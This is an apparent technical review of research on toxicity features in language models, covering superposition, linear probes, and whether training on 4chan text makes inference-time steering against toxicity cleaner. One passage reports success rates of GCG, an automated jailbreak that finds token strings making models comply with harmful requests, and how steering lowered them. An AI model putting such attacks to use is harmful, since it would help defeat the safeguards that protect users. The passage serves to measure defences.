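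Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off when they define entanglement, since freeing one of three features in a plane pushes the other two together. In the experiment they use the average of the other features as a baseline, but don't discuss whether it rose. In a large model, the effect on the other features may be small. If a model stored 100,000 features in 2,048 dimensions, giving toxicity a whole dimension would reduce the others' combined capacity by about 0.05 percent. The loss would matter only if it were concentrated in a few neighbouring features that someone cares about.

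### Features that occur together

The toy features differ from toxicity in scale, but a more important difference is that the chains in the experiment are unrelated to each other, whereas toxic text tends to be angry and often contains profanity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of a widely used set of prompts for testing toxic generation, notes that swear words often convey toxicity and that mentions of minority groups co-occur with hateful language. It also found that GPT-2 was slightly more likely to swear after a prompt that contained swearing, and to mention a minority after a prompt that mentioned one.

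Correlation changes which features should share a direction. In the one-dimensional example, representing two features as opposites gives a loss of twice the probability that both are present. If every toxic text were also angry, that loss would be 2*q*, and dropping toxicity would be better, with a loss of *q*. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sets of features that always occurred together. When the networks had enough room, they gave these features perpendicular directions. With less room they placed them side by side, and with even less they merged each pair into one direction, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and lost the difference between the two.

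On this account, toxicity and anger should be among the features least likely to be represented as opposites, because they often appear together. A model would more likely pair toxicity with a feature that rarely appears in the same text, perhaps a term from marine biology. If it lacked the space to represent toxicity and anger separately, it would represent them as nearly the same feature.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between correlated features can be useful in itself. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text instead of random numbers. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. This way, the researchers still know every feature, and the words co-occur as they do in ordinary writing.

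In these networks "Christmas" overlaps with "December", which helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" when both words are present. If a text lists all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The effect of context is stronger for "Beatles", which the network could barely reconstruct when it was the only word in the input, but reconstructed much better when related words, such as the band members' surnames, were present too. Reconstruction was better in context than in isolation in 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative constant kept the network from adding the word to every text about music.

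Elhage and colleagues found no such benefit in their correlated pairs. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the artificial data, in which a few underlying patterns did not account for most of the variation. In real text, a few broad subjects explain much of the variation in which words appear together, and a network can be more efficient by storing those subjects.

They also tested which words a linear decoder could recover, measured by *R*², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder reconstructs. In the example of two features in one dimension, if each feature is present in 1 percent of texts, a ReLU decoder has an *R*² of 0.99 for both. The best linear decoder has only 0.5, because a linear function of *h* can't set only the negative values, which belong to the other feature, to zero.

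In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the directions of the 522 most frequent words overlapped, but a linear decoder could still recover the words. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining words, a little over half, well enough.

This evidence comes from real text and fits the premise that frequent features are easier to read linearly. But the frequent words still overlapped. In a separate test on the months of the year, a linear decoder reached an *R*² of 0.98 although no two months were perpendicular. Reconstructing a value is also harder than classifying. In the one-dimensional example, a linear classifier with a threshold of *h* > 0.5 would be wrong only when both features were present, so the counts of 522 and 4,073 don't translate into probe accuracy.

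### Lack of room and shared meaning

Toxicity might therefore overlap with another feature for at least two reasons. Unrelated features share a direction because the model lacks room to store them separately. Features with related meanings overlap because the presence of one is evidence for the other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between "incidental" and "structural" interference. Its example of incidental interference is marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model can store in the same dimensions because they almost never come up together. Its example of structural interference is the days of the week, which overlap because the model needs to represent their order.

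The two can't be separated completely, since related features may also overlap more when space is short. As Prieto and colleagues widened their autoencoder, the directions for the months became perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly arrangement. Clusters of related words also faded, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. This happened because storing shared subjects requires smaller weights than storing each word separately. A language model trained with weight decay may therefore keep some overlap between related features even when it has room to remove it.

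Some of the overlap between toxicity and related features comes from how researchers define the toxicity direction. Lee and colleagues describe their probe vector for GPT-2 Medium as an aggregate of all the signals that help classify a text as toxic. Suppose a model stores swearing, insults and threats along three perpendicular directions, and a probe adds them with equal weight. The probe direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of the three. Changing the training data cannot reduce this overlap, because toxicity consists of swearing, insults and threats.

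The aggregate also varies from layer to layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) fitted toxicity probes at multiple layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, and the directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Of the toxic directions Duan and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, those from two middle layers pointed mostly towards swear words, while those from the last two layers pointed towards single letters and words like "the". A feature might therefore be close to profanity in one layer but not in another, so a single figure for the entanglement of toxicity in a whole model would mean little.

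More toxic text could plausibly reduce overlap caused by having too few dimensions. If toxicity became frequent enough, the arrangement with the lowest loss would give it a direction further from unrelated features, as in the table above. More toxic text could also help if the model had not learned to recognise some kinds of toxicity. In both cases, the added text could be of any type, as long as there was enough of it.

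Overlap from shared meaning depends on which features occur together, so adding more text with the same correlations shouldn't reduce it much and might increase it. The 4chan posts combine hostility with slang, profanity and frequent mentions of minorities. Training on them could strengthen a model's association of hostility with slurs, and also with the names of minorities, which are weaker evidence of it.

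Text in which these features appear separately could weaken the associations. Polite arguments that a minority is inferior and friendly messages full of swearing both separate toxicity from profanity. Angry complaints about a late train separate it from anger, and ordinary news about minorities separates it from identity terms. Only some of these texts are toxic, but a filter based on a toxicity classifier may remove the friendly swearing along with the abuse. The forum also supplies some useful cases, since most of its posts scored below 0.5 for toxicity. If Li and colleagues' corpus did reduce overlap with slang, the harmless posts may be part of the reason.

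The distinction also changes what counts as damage. If toxicity overlaps with marine biology only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate, then a model that gets worse at marine biology after steering or erasure does so because of how it stores features, not because the two subjects are related. If toxicity overlaps with anger, some loss may be unavoidable, because anger is a large part of what makes a text toxic. A developer who wants a model to write a furious but harmless letter of complaint needs to separate the two, while one who runs a customer service line may not mind if the model loses some ability to express anger.

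Researchers could also compare feature directions in Li and colleagues' models to find out which kind of overlap the added text reduced. They would need to measure how close toxicity is to unrelated features, such as recipes, chess and organic chemistry, and to related ones, such as anger and slang. If lack of room were the problem, toxicity in the 4chan model should have moved away from the closest unrelated features. The unrelated set would have to be very large, because toxicity could overlap with any of hundreds of thousands of features, and a handful of subjects would probably miss the one that matters. The related set is easier to test. If toxicity were still as close to anger and slang as before, more 4chan text wouldn't have separated the features a developer is most likely to disturb.

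## Whether separability implies low entanglement or easy steering

Li and colleagues inferred lower entanglement in their larger models from probe accuracy alone. A calculation with only two features can test whether that inference is valid.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose toxicity moves an activation by 1 along a unit vector *t* in toxic sentences and by −1 in harmless ones. Slang has its own unit vector *s*, whose cosine similarity with *t* is ρ. The amount of slang varies widely between sentences, and toxic sentences contain no more of it on average than harmless ones. Everything else the model encodes adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ in every direction.

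A probe that measured activations along *t* would also pick up slang, which varies so much that it would drown out the toxicity. The best probe therefore uses only the part of *t* at right angles to *s*. This part has length √(1 − ρ²), so the average sentence now lies that far from the boundary instead of 1. The noise is as large as before, and the probe's accuracy is

Φ(√(1 − ρ²) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

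| Overlap ρ | Margin | Accuracy, σ = 0.1 | Accuracy, σ = 0.3 | Accuracy, σ = 1 | Angle between probe and feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.1% | 0° |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 82.0% | 24° |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 72.6% | 53° |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 99.9% | 85.1% | 62.3% | 72° |

A probe can detect toxicity almost perfectly when the noise is low, even if the toxicity direction nearly coincides with the slang direction. If the noise is high, the probe gets about one sentence in six wrong even when the two directions are at right angles. Comparing these two models by probe accuracy would therefore identify the wrong one as less entangled.

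More overlap lowers accuracy if the noise stays the same, so premise 3 has some basis. But moderate overlap lowers accuracy only slightly. At an overlap of ρ = 0.4, steering along *t* changes the slang reading by 40 percent as much as the toxicity reading, while the margin is 8 percent smaller than with no overlap. When ρ is small, interference grows in proportion to ρ, and the loss of margin grows in proportion to ρ².

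The average gain in head accuracy in Li and colleagues' 4chan model was 0.9 points. For a head with an accuracy of 75 percent, a gain of that size requires the ratio of margin to noise to rise by about 4 percent. A fall in overlap from 0.80 to 0.78 would produce that rise. A 4 percent increase in the distance between toxic and harmless sentences, or a similar fall in noise, would also produce it with no change in any direction. If the overlap had started at 0.4, removing it completely would have added less than two points to the accuracy.

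The probe loses margin only if slang varies among the test sentences, so the choice of sentences matters too. If slang varied no more than the noise, an overlap of 0.8 would have the same effect on accuracy as a margin of 0.82, not 0.60. If slang didn't vary at all, overlap would have no effect. Slang probably varies little among ToxiGen's machine-generated sentences, so a probe could score well on them even if toxicity overlapped closely with slang.

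### The probe's direction and the feature's direction

At an overlap of 0.8, the best probe points 53 degrees away from the toxicity direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) both describe this discrepancy.

The effect of steering therefore depends on which direction researchers use. Many use the difference between the mean activations of toxic and harmless examples. In the two-feature model, slang cancels out of this difference, which leaves toxicity's own direction. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes built from mean differences were about as accurate as logistic regression, and that their directions had more influence on the model's output. But if the toxic examples contain more slang than the harmless ones, the mean difference includes part of the slang direction, even when the two features are at right angles.

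Whether overlap causes damage also depends on how later layers read slang. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector a feature adds to the activation (its representation vector) from the vector used to recover the feature's value (its probe vector). In the paper's example, the representation vectors of "cat" and "happy" overlap, but linear probes can still recover both features exactly because each probe vector is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector.

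The next table applies this distinction to toxicity and slang with an overlap of 0.8. It gives the change in slang when steering lowers toxicity by one unit.

| Direction subtracted | If later layers read along the features' own directions | If later layers read with the best probes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity's own direction | Slang falls by 0.8 | No change |
| The best probe's direction | No change | Slang rises by 0.8 |

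The usual definition of interference assumes the first kind of reading. But training rewards accurate predictions, and the best probes give more accurate readings, so a real model's readings may be closer to the second kind. In that case, subtracting toxicity's own direction could be harmless despite a large overlap, but subtracting a probe vector, as Lee and colleagues did in GPT-2 Medium, would disturb slang.

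Garg and colleagues prove that, as with "cat" and "happy", linear probes can recover every feature in a large set even when many of the features have highly correlated directions. Linear readability therefore doesn't logically require low entanglement, but it does require enough dimensions. If a text contains *k* features at once, linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with *k*², ignoring logarithmic factors, while non-linear decoding needs a number that grows with *k*. These dimensions keep each probe away from the other features' directions, though the feature directions themselves can be close together.

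A probe for a heavily overlapping feature needs larger weights to produce the same reading, and larger weights amplify noise. At an overlap of 0.95, the weights must be 3.2 times as large as with no overlap. A noisy model therefore can't combine extreme overlap with accurate linear readings, but moderate overlap reduces their accuracy only slightly.

### What a high separation score reflects

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether separation predicts steerability in six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. For each set, they computed the difference μ between the mean activations for desired and undesired answers, and then a signal-to-noise ratio,

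SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋).

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances in every dimension. The researchers then added multiples of μ to the model's activations on new questions. They measured steerability by how much the model's preference for the desired answer rose with each multiple.

The correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. Removing average differences between datasets left it at 0.74, as did removing differences between layers. Some of this correlation may come from how the two are measured, since a longer μ raises the ratio and also makes each multiple of μ a larger push. On the persona questions, though, the full ratio predicted steerability better than the length of μ alone in most models.

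To investigate the cause, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from features with known directions. One target feature was stronger on average in one group than in the other, and between 20 and 120 background features were active at random. Over 6,000 runs, they varied the gap between the groups, the number of active features and the largest overlap between any two directions.

| Property of the artificial data | Rank correlation with SNR |
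|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between μ and the target's true direction | 0.91 |
| Number of active background features | −0.33 |
| Largest overlap between any two features | −0.01 |

A high ratio thus indicated that the steering vector pointed in the right direction, but it did not measure how close that direction was to those of other features.

The near-zero result for overlap comes from feature sets whose largest overlaps ranged only from 0.04 to 0.24. In the two-feature model, an overlap of 0.24 shrinks the margin by 3 percent. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect from heavier overlap, such as the average of about 0.8 in Li and colleagues' toy transformer. The largest overlap in a set may also be between two features other than the target.

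Comparing runs with the same settings is more informative. Bhattarai and Alhanai fixed the number of features, the number of active features and the permitted overlap, and varied only the gap and the random seed. The median correlation between the ratio and recovery of the true direction was 0.92. Separation increased in these runs because the groups moved apart, while the limit on overlap stayed the same. The same could have happened in the model trained on 4chan text.

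The ratio is strongly linked to recovery here largely because the errors in μ came from sampling. The background features had the same distribution in both groups, so μ missed the true direction only because each run averaged over just 400 pairs. With enough pairs, μ would point in the right direction however small the gap. Real datasets can have errors that more examples won't fix. If the toxic and harmless sentences differ in genre, for example, that difference becomes part of μ and raises the ratio. A high ratio means only that the data give a reliable estimate of whatever distinguishes the two groups.

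The ratio also differs from probe accuracy because it includes noise from every dimension, while a probe can ignore the dimensions that don't help. With σ = 0.3 and no overlap, a probe in the two-feature model is nearly perfect. With the same noise in 64 dimensions, the ratio is 0.35, and in 2,048 dimensions it is 0.01. A correlation between the ratio and steerability is therefore not direct evidence that steering is easier when probes are more accurate.

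### Studies in which separation predicts steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, found a similar relationship using *d*′. Braun steered Llama 2 7B towards 36 behaviours with mean differences. Where *d*′ along the steering direction was higher, steering had a larger average effect and made the desired answer less likely on fewer questions. The share of such questions ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

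The result was less clear for directions that classifiers had learned. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis found directions along which the two groups hardly overlapped, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. A probe would have been nearly perfectly accurate for both the more and less steerable behaviours, although *d*′ was still lower for the less steerable ones. However, Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier could separate 1,000 of them even if their labels were random.

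*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a measure called linear accessibility, which is closer to the model's own output and requires no trained probe. Billa applied the model's output matrix, which normally scores next tokens from the final activation, to activations from earlier layers and recorded how often the correct token scored highest.

Billa compared 24 concepts in five models, using prompts with two possible answers. A concept's highest linear accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase steering produced in the probability of the target answer. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that were barely accessible and barely steerable. Among the more accessible concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

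A trained probe was a much poorer guide to steering. In Gemma-2-2B, logistic regression was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. The choice of layer mattered even for a simple fact: when Billa steered from London towards Paris at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 changed nothing. A concept can be separable at a layer without lying along a direction that affects the output when steered there.

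Billa also measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. In three models, the ratio of intended effect to side effect correlated with linear accessibility at 0.63 to 0.65. But accessibility already predicts the intended effect, so the ratio would rise with accessibility even if side effects were the same for every concept. The correlation therefore doesn't show that steering more separable concepts has smaller side effects.

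Linear accessibility is also hard to apply to toxicity because it requires a single correct token. A list of swear words could replace that token, but a hostile remark such as the one about counting the spoons doesn't depend on any particular word.

### Studies in which it doesn't

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers expressed each behaviour. The correlation between the separation of the training examples and the average rating was −0.045, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. The difference from Bhattarai and Alhanai's 0.76 is therefore probably not due to chance.

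In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026), Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues studied toxicity in the sense of poisonous proteins. They fitted linear probes to ProGen2, a model that generates proteins, and tested them on species absent from the training data. The probes became more accurate in later layers before levelling off, so the model encoded toxicity in a linearly readable form.

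Steering with the mean difference didn't give reliable control. When Fernández Burda and colleagues intervened at every layer, adding the toxicity direction and removing it both lowered the share of proteins that a classifier predicted to be toxic. The proteins also became less like natural ones and less likely to fold properly, so the intervention had apparently damaged generation in general. Adding the direction raised toxicity and removing it lowered toxicity only when the intervention was limited to the last two layers. This fits Billa's finding that a direction has to be aligned with the output to be useful for steering.

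The same mistake is possible with text, because a classifier will usually give gibberish a low toxicity score. A study that reported only toxicity would count a broken model as a success.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined individual cases in which a language model failed on medical questions. The probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002). The paper also estimates that 88 percent of the signal separating the contrasted cases overlapped with computation that the task required. The property was therefore decodable but heavily entangled, which is the most direct evidence against premise 3 from a real language model. However, toxicity may overlap less than medical failures do with the computation a model needs for its task.

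### Why the results disagree

The studies use the word "separation" for different quantities, and they also measure the success of steering differently.

| Study | Measure of separation | Measure of steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared distance between means, divided by variance | Shift in preference between two answers | Correlation of 0.76 |
| Braun | *d*′ along the steering direction | Shift in preference between two answers | Larger shift with better separation |
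| Billa | Share of correct tokens from the output matrix | Rise in the probability of one token | Correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Bas and Novak | Difference between means | Rating of free text | Correlation of −0.045 |
| Fernández Burda and colleagues | Probe accuracy | Predicted toxicity of generated proteins | Accurate probes but unreliable steering |

Bas and Novak used the difference between the groups' means without dividing it by the spread within the groups. Two behaviours can have the same difference in means even if the groups overlap heavily for one and not at all for the other. Their description is also ambiguous. It refers in one place to a difference in activations and in another to a difference in how strongly the training examples expressed the behaviour, but neither version accounts for spread.

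Their outcome measure is also the average rating after steering, not the change that steering caused, so a behaviour the model already shows can score well even with an ineffective vector. Expression of a behaviour rose with gentle steering but fell with stronger steering, as the answers became incoherent. A longer vector steers more strongly at the same setting, so it can pass the best strength at a lower setting. Well-separated behaviours could therefore score badly if their vectors are longer and the researchers steered them too strongly.

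Finally, the 50 behaviours have little in common. For personality traits, steering was about as effective as prompting, with an average score of 91 against 88 for prompting. For public figures it was far worse, with 51 against 89. Differences like these can obscure a relationship between separation and steering effectiveness. Billa found a correlation of only 0.18 when comparing concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of answers. The much higher figures came only after controlling for those differences.

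Separation therefore seems to predict steerability when researchers measure it relative to spread, along either the steering direction or the one the model's output uses. Almost all the evidence comes from short answers, where success means making one token more likely. But detoxification requires long passages that are both harmless and sensible. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test fluency in longer text, and they acknowledge that better separation could make steering more effective while making the text worse.

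### Forecasting side effects

To predict damage from overlap, researchers need a list of feature directions. A sparse autoencoder provides one by learning to rebuild each activation from a small subset of many thousands of features, each with its own direction. These may not be exactly the features the model uses, but researchers can use them to approximate entanglement.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether features in crowded regions are harder to steer. They pushed several models along features associated with refusal and recorded the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded features needed smaller pushes. The rank correlation between push size and average similarity to the 50 nearest features was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

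Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one feature also moves its neighbours, so overlap would make steering easier if the neighbours produce the same behaviour. This could apply to toxicity. If the nearest neighbours of insults are threats and slurs, a push against insults would reduce all three, but if they are slang and anger, the overlap would mostly cause damage.

Khan and colleagues increased refusal but didn't try to suppress it, and they left side effects for later work, so their experiment gives developers only part of the information they need. Their keyword test caught only 57.5 percent of refusals, so their estimates of the push needed are probably too high. Steering crowded features may take a smaller push and still cause more damage for the same change in behaviour.

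*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Evan Duan, 2026) tests whether statistics available before steering can predict its side effects. Duan selected 300 features in each of four models, added each feature's direction at a fixed strength, and measured side effects by counting how many features in a later layer changed noticeably.

The best predictor of the number of features disturbed differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was crowding, the average overlap with the nearest features, which had a correlation of 0.47, as expected from premise 4. In Pythia-70M, measures of crowding alone had no predictive value. The best predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B was the size of the feature's direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46 respectively.

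Duan then used the statistics to choose features that should steer cleanly and tested them on new text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 26 percent fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy. In GPT-2 small the reduction was 13 percent, but it wasn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Pythia-70M showed no significant reduction. The method could help developers choose among candidate features, but they would have to find out which statistics work for each model.

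The results for frequency are more relevant to toxic training data. In Duan's experiment, a feature's frequency predicted almost nothing about the side effects of steering it, though it should have if frequent features have more distinct directions and steering along such directions has fewer side effects. The correlation between the number of disturbed features and the number predicted from frequency alone was 0.00 in GPT-2 small, −0.05 in Pythia-70M, 0.14 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B.

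This is weak evidence against the argument for toxic training data. Duan measured how often each feature was active in 2,048 short passages from Wikipedia, which is a poor guide to its frequency in the models' training data. The selection also left out features that were almost never active, which may be the most likely to share a direction. Features also differ in many ways besides frequency. A fairer test would compare the same feature across models trained on different amounts of relevant text, steering each model to the same change in behaviour and measuring the damage to ordinary text.

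## Steering models that have seen more toxic text

If training on toxic text reduces the overlap between toxicity and other features, steering should do less damage to a model that has seen more toxic text. For the same fall in toxicity, a model trained with 4chan text should lose less of its ability to predict ordinary text than one trained on C4 alone. Li and colleagues steered their models and measured both toxicity and this loss.

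### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the steering method to make models more truthful. Applied to toxicity, it has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for toxicity to the activations of each attention head, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Rank the heads by this accuracy and select the best ones.
3. For each selected head *h*, choose a unit vector θₕ that points from harmless towards toxic activations, and compute σₕ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.
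4. Whenever the model generates a token, replace the activation *x*ₕ of each selected head with *x*ₕ − ασₕθₕ.

The strength α is the same for every head. Multiplying it by σₕ adjusts for activations varying more in some heads than in others. The original experiments used 48 heads and a strength of 15. Li and colleagues used 30 heads and strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). Even the weak setting moves an activation by four standard deviations, which takes a typical toxic sentence well past where most harmless sentences lie.

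*Inference-Time Intervention* compared several choices of θ, including a random direction, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Li and colleagues don't say which direction they used for toxicity or which sentences they computed it from.

### Results at each strength

Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, then used Perspective API to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They measured damage by the cross-entropy loss on a sample of ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the one whose corpus included 10 percent 4chan text.

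| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10 percent model was more toxic than the clean one on both tests, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. The contrast was sharpest at the weak setting, which lowered the ToxiGen score by two thirds in the 10 percent model but only an eighth in the clean one.

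Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 10 percent model and 0.28 in the clean one. With strong steering, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct next token therefore fell by about 46 percent and 24 percent, respectively. The ToxiGen score of 2.63 thus comes from a badly impaired model. Some of its low toxicity may reflect incoherent text, as in the protein models that Fernández Burda and colleagues steered. The loss can't show whether this happened, because it measures how well the steered model predicts existing text, not whether its continuations make sense.

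Li and colleagues write that the weakly steered 10 percent model is less toxic than all the baselines and has the lowest loss. The toxicity claim is true on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts the strongly steered clean model was less toxic, and the weakly steered clean model had a slightly lower loss.

They also tested whether steering protects the models against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 percent for the 10 percent model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 10 percent model. If the requests are treated as independent, a 7.5-point gap between the models would arise by chance about one time in eight. The 10 percent model was also more impaired at this strength,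 so some attacks may have failed because it could no longer write a usable answer.

### Comparing the models at equal loss

The same steering strength can affect models very differently, so equal strength is a poor basis for comparing them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that one probe-based method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on a Llama model than on two others. It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity at the same loss, as the next table does. Figures marked ≈ are linearly interpolated between measured points.

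| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ≈34.5 | 16.3 | ≈23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | ≈13.4 | 20.4 | ≈18.1 |
| 2.85 | ≈21.4 | 8.2 | ≈14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | ≈7.8 | 13.3 | ≈13.7 |

On ToxiGen, the 10 percent model is clearly better throughout. With weak steering, it scores 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model still scores 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. The 10 percent model is therefore less toxic than the clean model, with roughly a tenth of the added loss.

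On RealToxicityPrompts, the lead of the model trained with 4chan text is about four points at the lowest loss and disappears by a loss of 2.88. A developer who wanted a score of about 13 on this test would gain nothing from the 4chan text.

The 10 percent model looks more steerable on RealToxicityPrompts when measured by the change in toxicity. At an added loss of 0.28, its score has fallen by about 33 points, compared with 18 for the clean model. But 15 of those 33 points only undo the toxicity that the 4chan text added, and developers care about the final score. The data can therefore support the claim that lower entanglement lets steering achieve a given change with less added loss, without supporting the practical advice.

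The difference between the tests may come from the text used to compute the steering directions. Li and colleagues fitted their head probes to ToxiGen sentences, and if they also computed the directions from these sentences, ToxiGen would be the easier test. RealToxicityPrompts would then better show how steering works on unfamiliar text. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *RealControlBench* when steering models to reason better. Improvements on the kind of reasoning problem used to find the direction did not consistently carry over to other kinds.

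### Did the activations move further?

At equal steering strength, the 10 percent model lost more general ability than the clean one. Lower entanglement should lead to a smaller loss, but only when the shifts are equal in length, and these shifts may have differed in length.

*Inference-Time Intervention* computes σ from the activations of both groups together, so σ includes the gap between the groups as well as the spread within them. For two groups of equal size, each with a standard deviation of *s* along θ, it is

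σ = *s*√(1 + *d*′²/4),

where *d*′ is the gap between the means divided by *s*. If a classifier along θ is 75 percent accurate, *d*′ is 1.35 and σ is 1.21*s*. If accuracy rises to 85 percent, *d*′ is 2.07 and σ is 1.44*s*, so the same nominal strength produces a shift 19 percent longer. Better separation therefore makes the intervention stronger even if no direction has rotated.

The rise in loss gives some idea of how much longer the shifts would have to be. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified transformer and proved that loss rises roughly with the square of the steering strength when steering is weak. By that rule, doubling the strength should quadruple the added loss.

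| Steering | Added loss, clean | Added loss, 10% | Square rule, starting from 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Strong | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The clean model follows the rule almost exactly, but the 10 percent model does not. Shifts 40 to 50 percent longer than in the clean model would account for the 10 percent model's losses at medium and strong settings, but they would also have raised the loss by about 0.06 at the weak setting, twice the observed rise. Even a 40 percent increase would require much better separation, with accuracy along θ rising from 75 to 91 percent. Longer shifts may explain part of the extra loss, but probably not all of it. Strong steering may also push the 10 percent model's activations into a range that its later layers can't handle.

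Longer shifts alone can't explain the ToxiGen result. If they were the only difference, steering the 10 percent model weakly would be like steering the clean model more strongly, and both models would follow the same curve of toxicity against loss. On ToxiGen the curves are far apart, so the 10 percent model must differ in some other way. On RealToxicityPrompts the curves nearly coincide at losses of 2.85 and above, so longer shifts would be enough to explain the 10 percent model's lower toxicity at equal steering strength in that range.

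The extra loss at equal strength is only weak evidence against the entanglement account, because the shifts may differ in length. Li and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty by publishing σ for the selected heads, or by repeating the experiment with shifts that are the same fraction of the activation's usual size in both models. Their published probe accuracies don't resolve it, because they come from the models with 0 and 25 percent 4chan text, while the detailed steering results come from those with 0 and 10 percent.

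### Beyond 10 percent

Li and colleagues also steered the other four mixtures and tested them on ToxiGen. Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20 percent. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10 percent and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. This pattern appeared at all three steering strengths.

They conclude that too much toxic data can make toxicity less steerable. But the steered score depends on how toxic the model was before steering as well as on how well steering works. Weak steering cut the 10 percent model's toxicity to about a third, from 49.5 to 16.3. If a model with more 4chan text started at 60 and steering again left a third, it would end at 20. Its steered score would be higher even though steering removed the same proportion of toxicity and more points in total. A rise in the steered score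 after 10 percent therefore does not by itself show that separability and steerability diverge there, even though prompted detection of toxicity kept improving up to 25 percent.

Steering could also become less effective because the number of steered heads is fixed. With more toxic text in training, more heads may contribute to toxic output, so changing 30 of them would leave more of the mechanism intact. This could happen even if toxicity were highly separable in every head. Steering 60 heads in the 20 and 25 percent models would test this explanation, provided the researchers again compared toxicity at equal loss.

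The U-shaped curve compares models at equal steering strength, and Li and colleagues report the steered loss only for the 0 and 10 percent models. Part of the dip at 10 percent could therefore come from effectively stronger steering, which would also raise the loss more. Computing the loss for the remaining models would show whether 10 percent is still the best share after accounting for the damage from steering.

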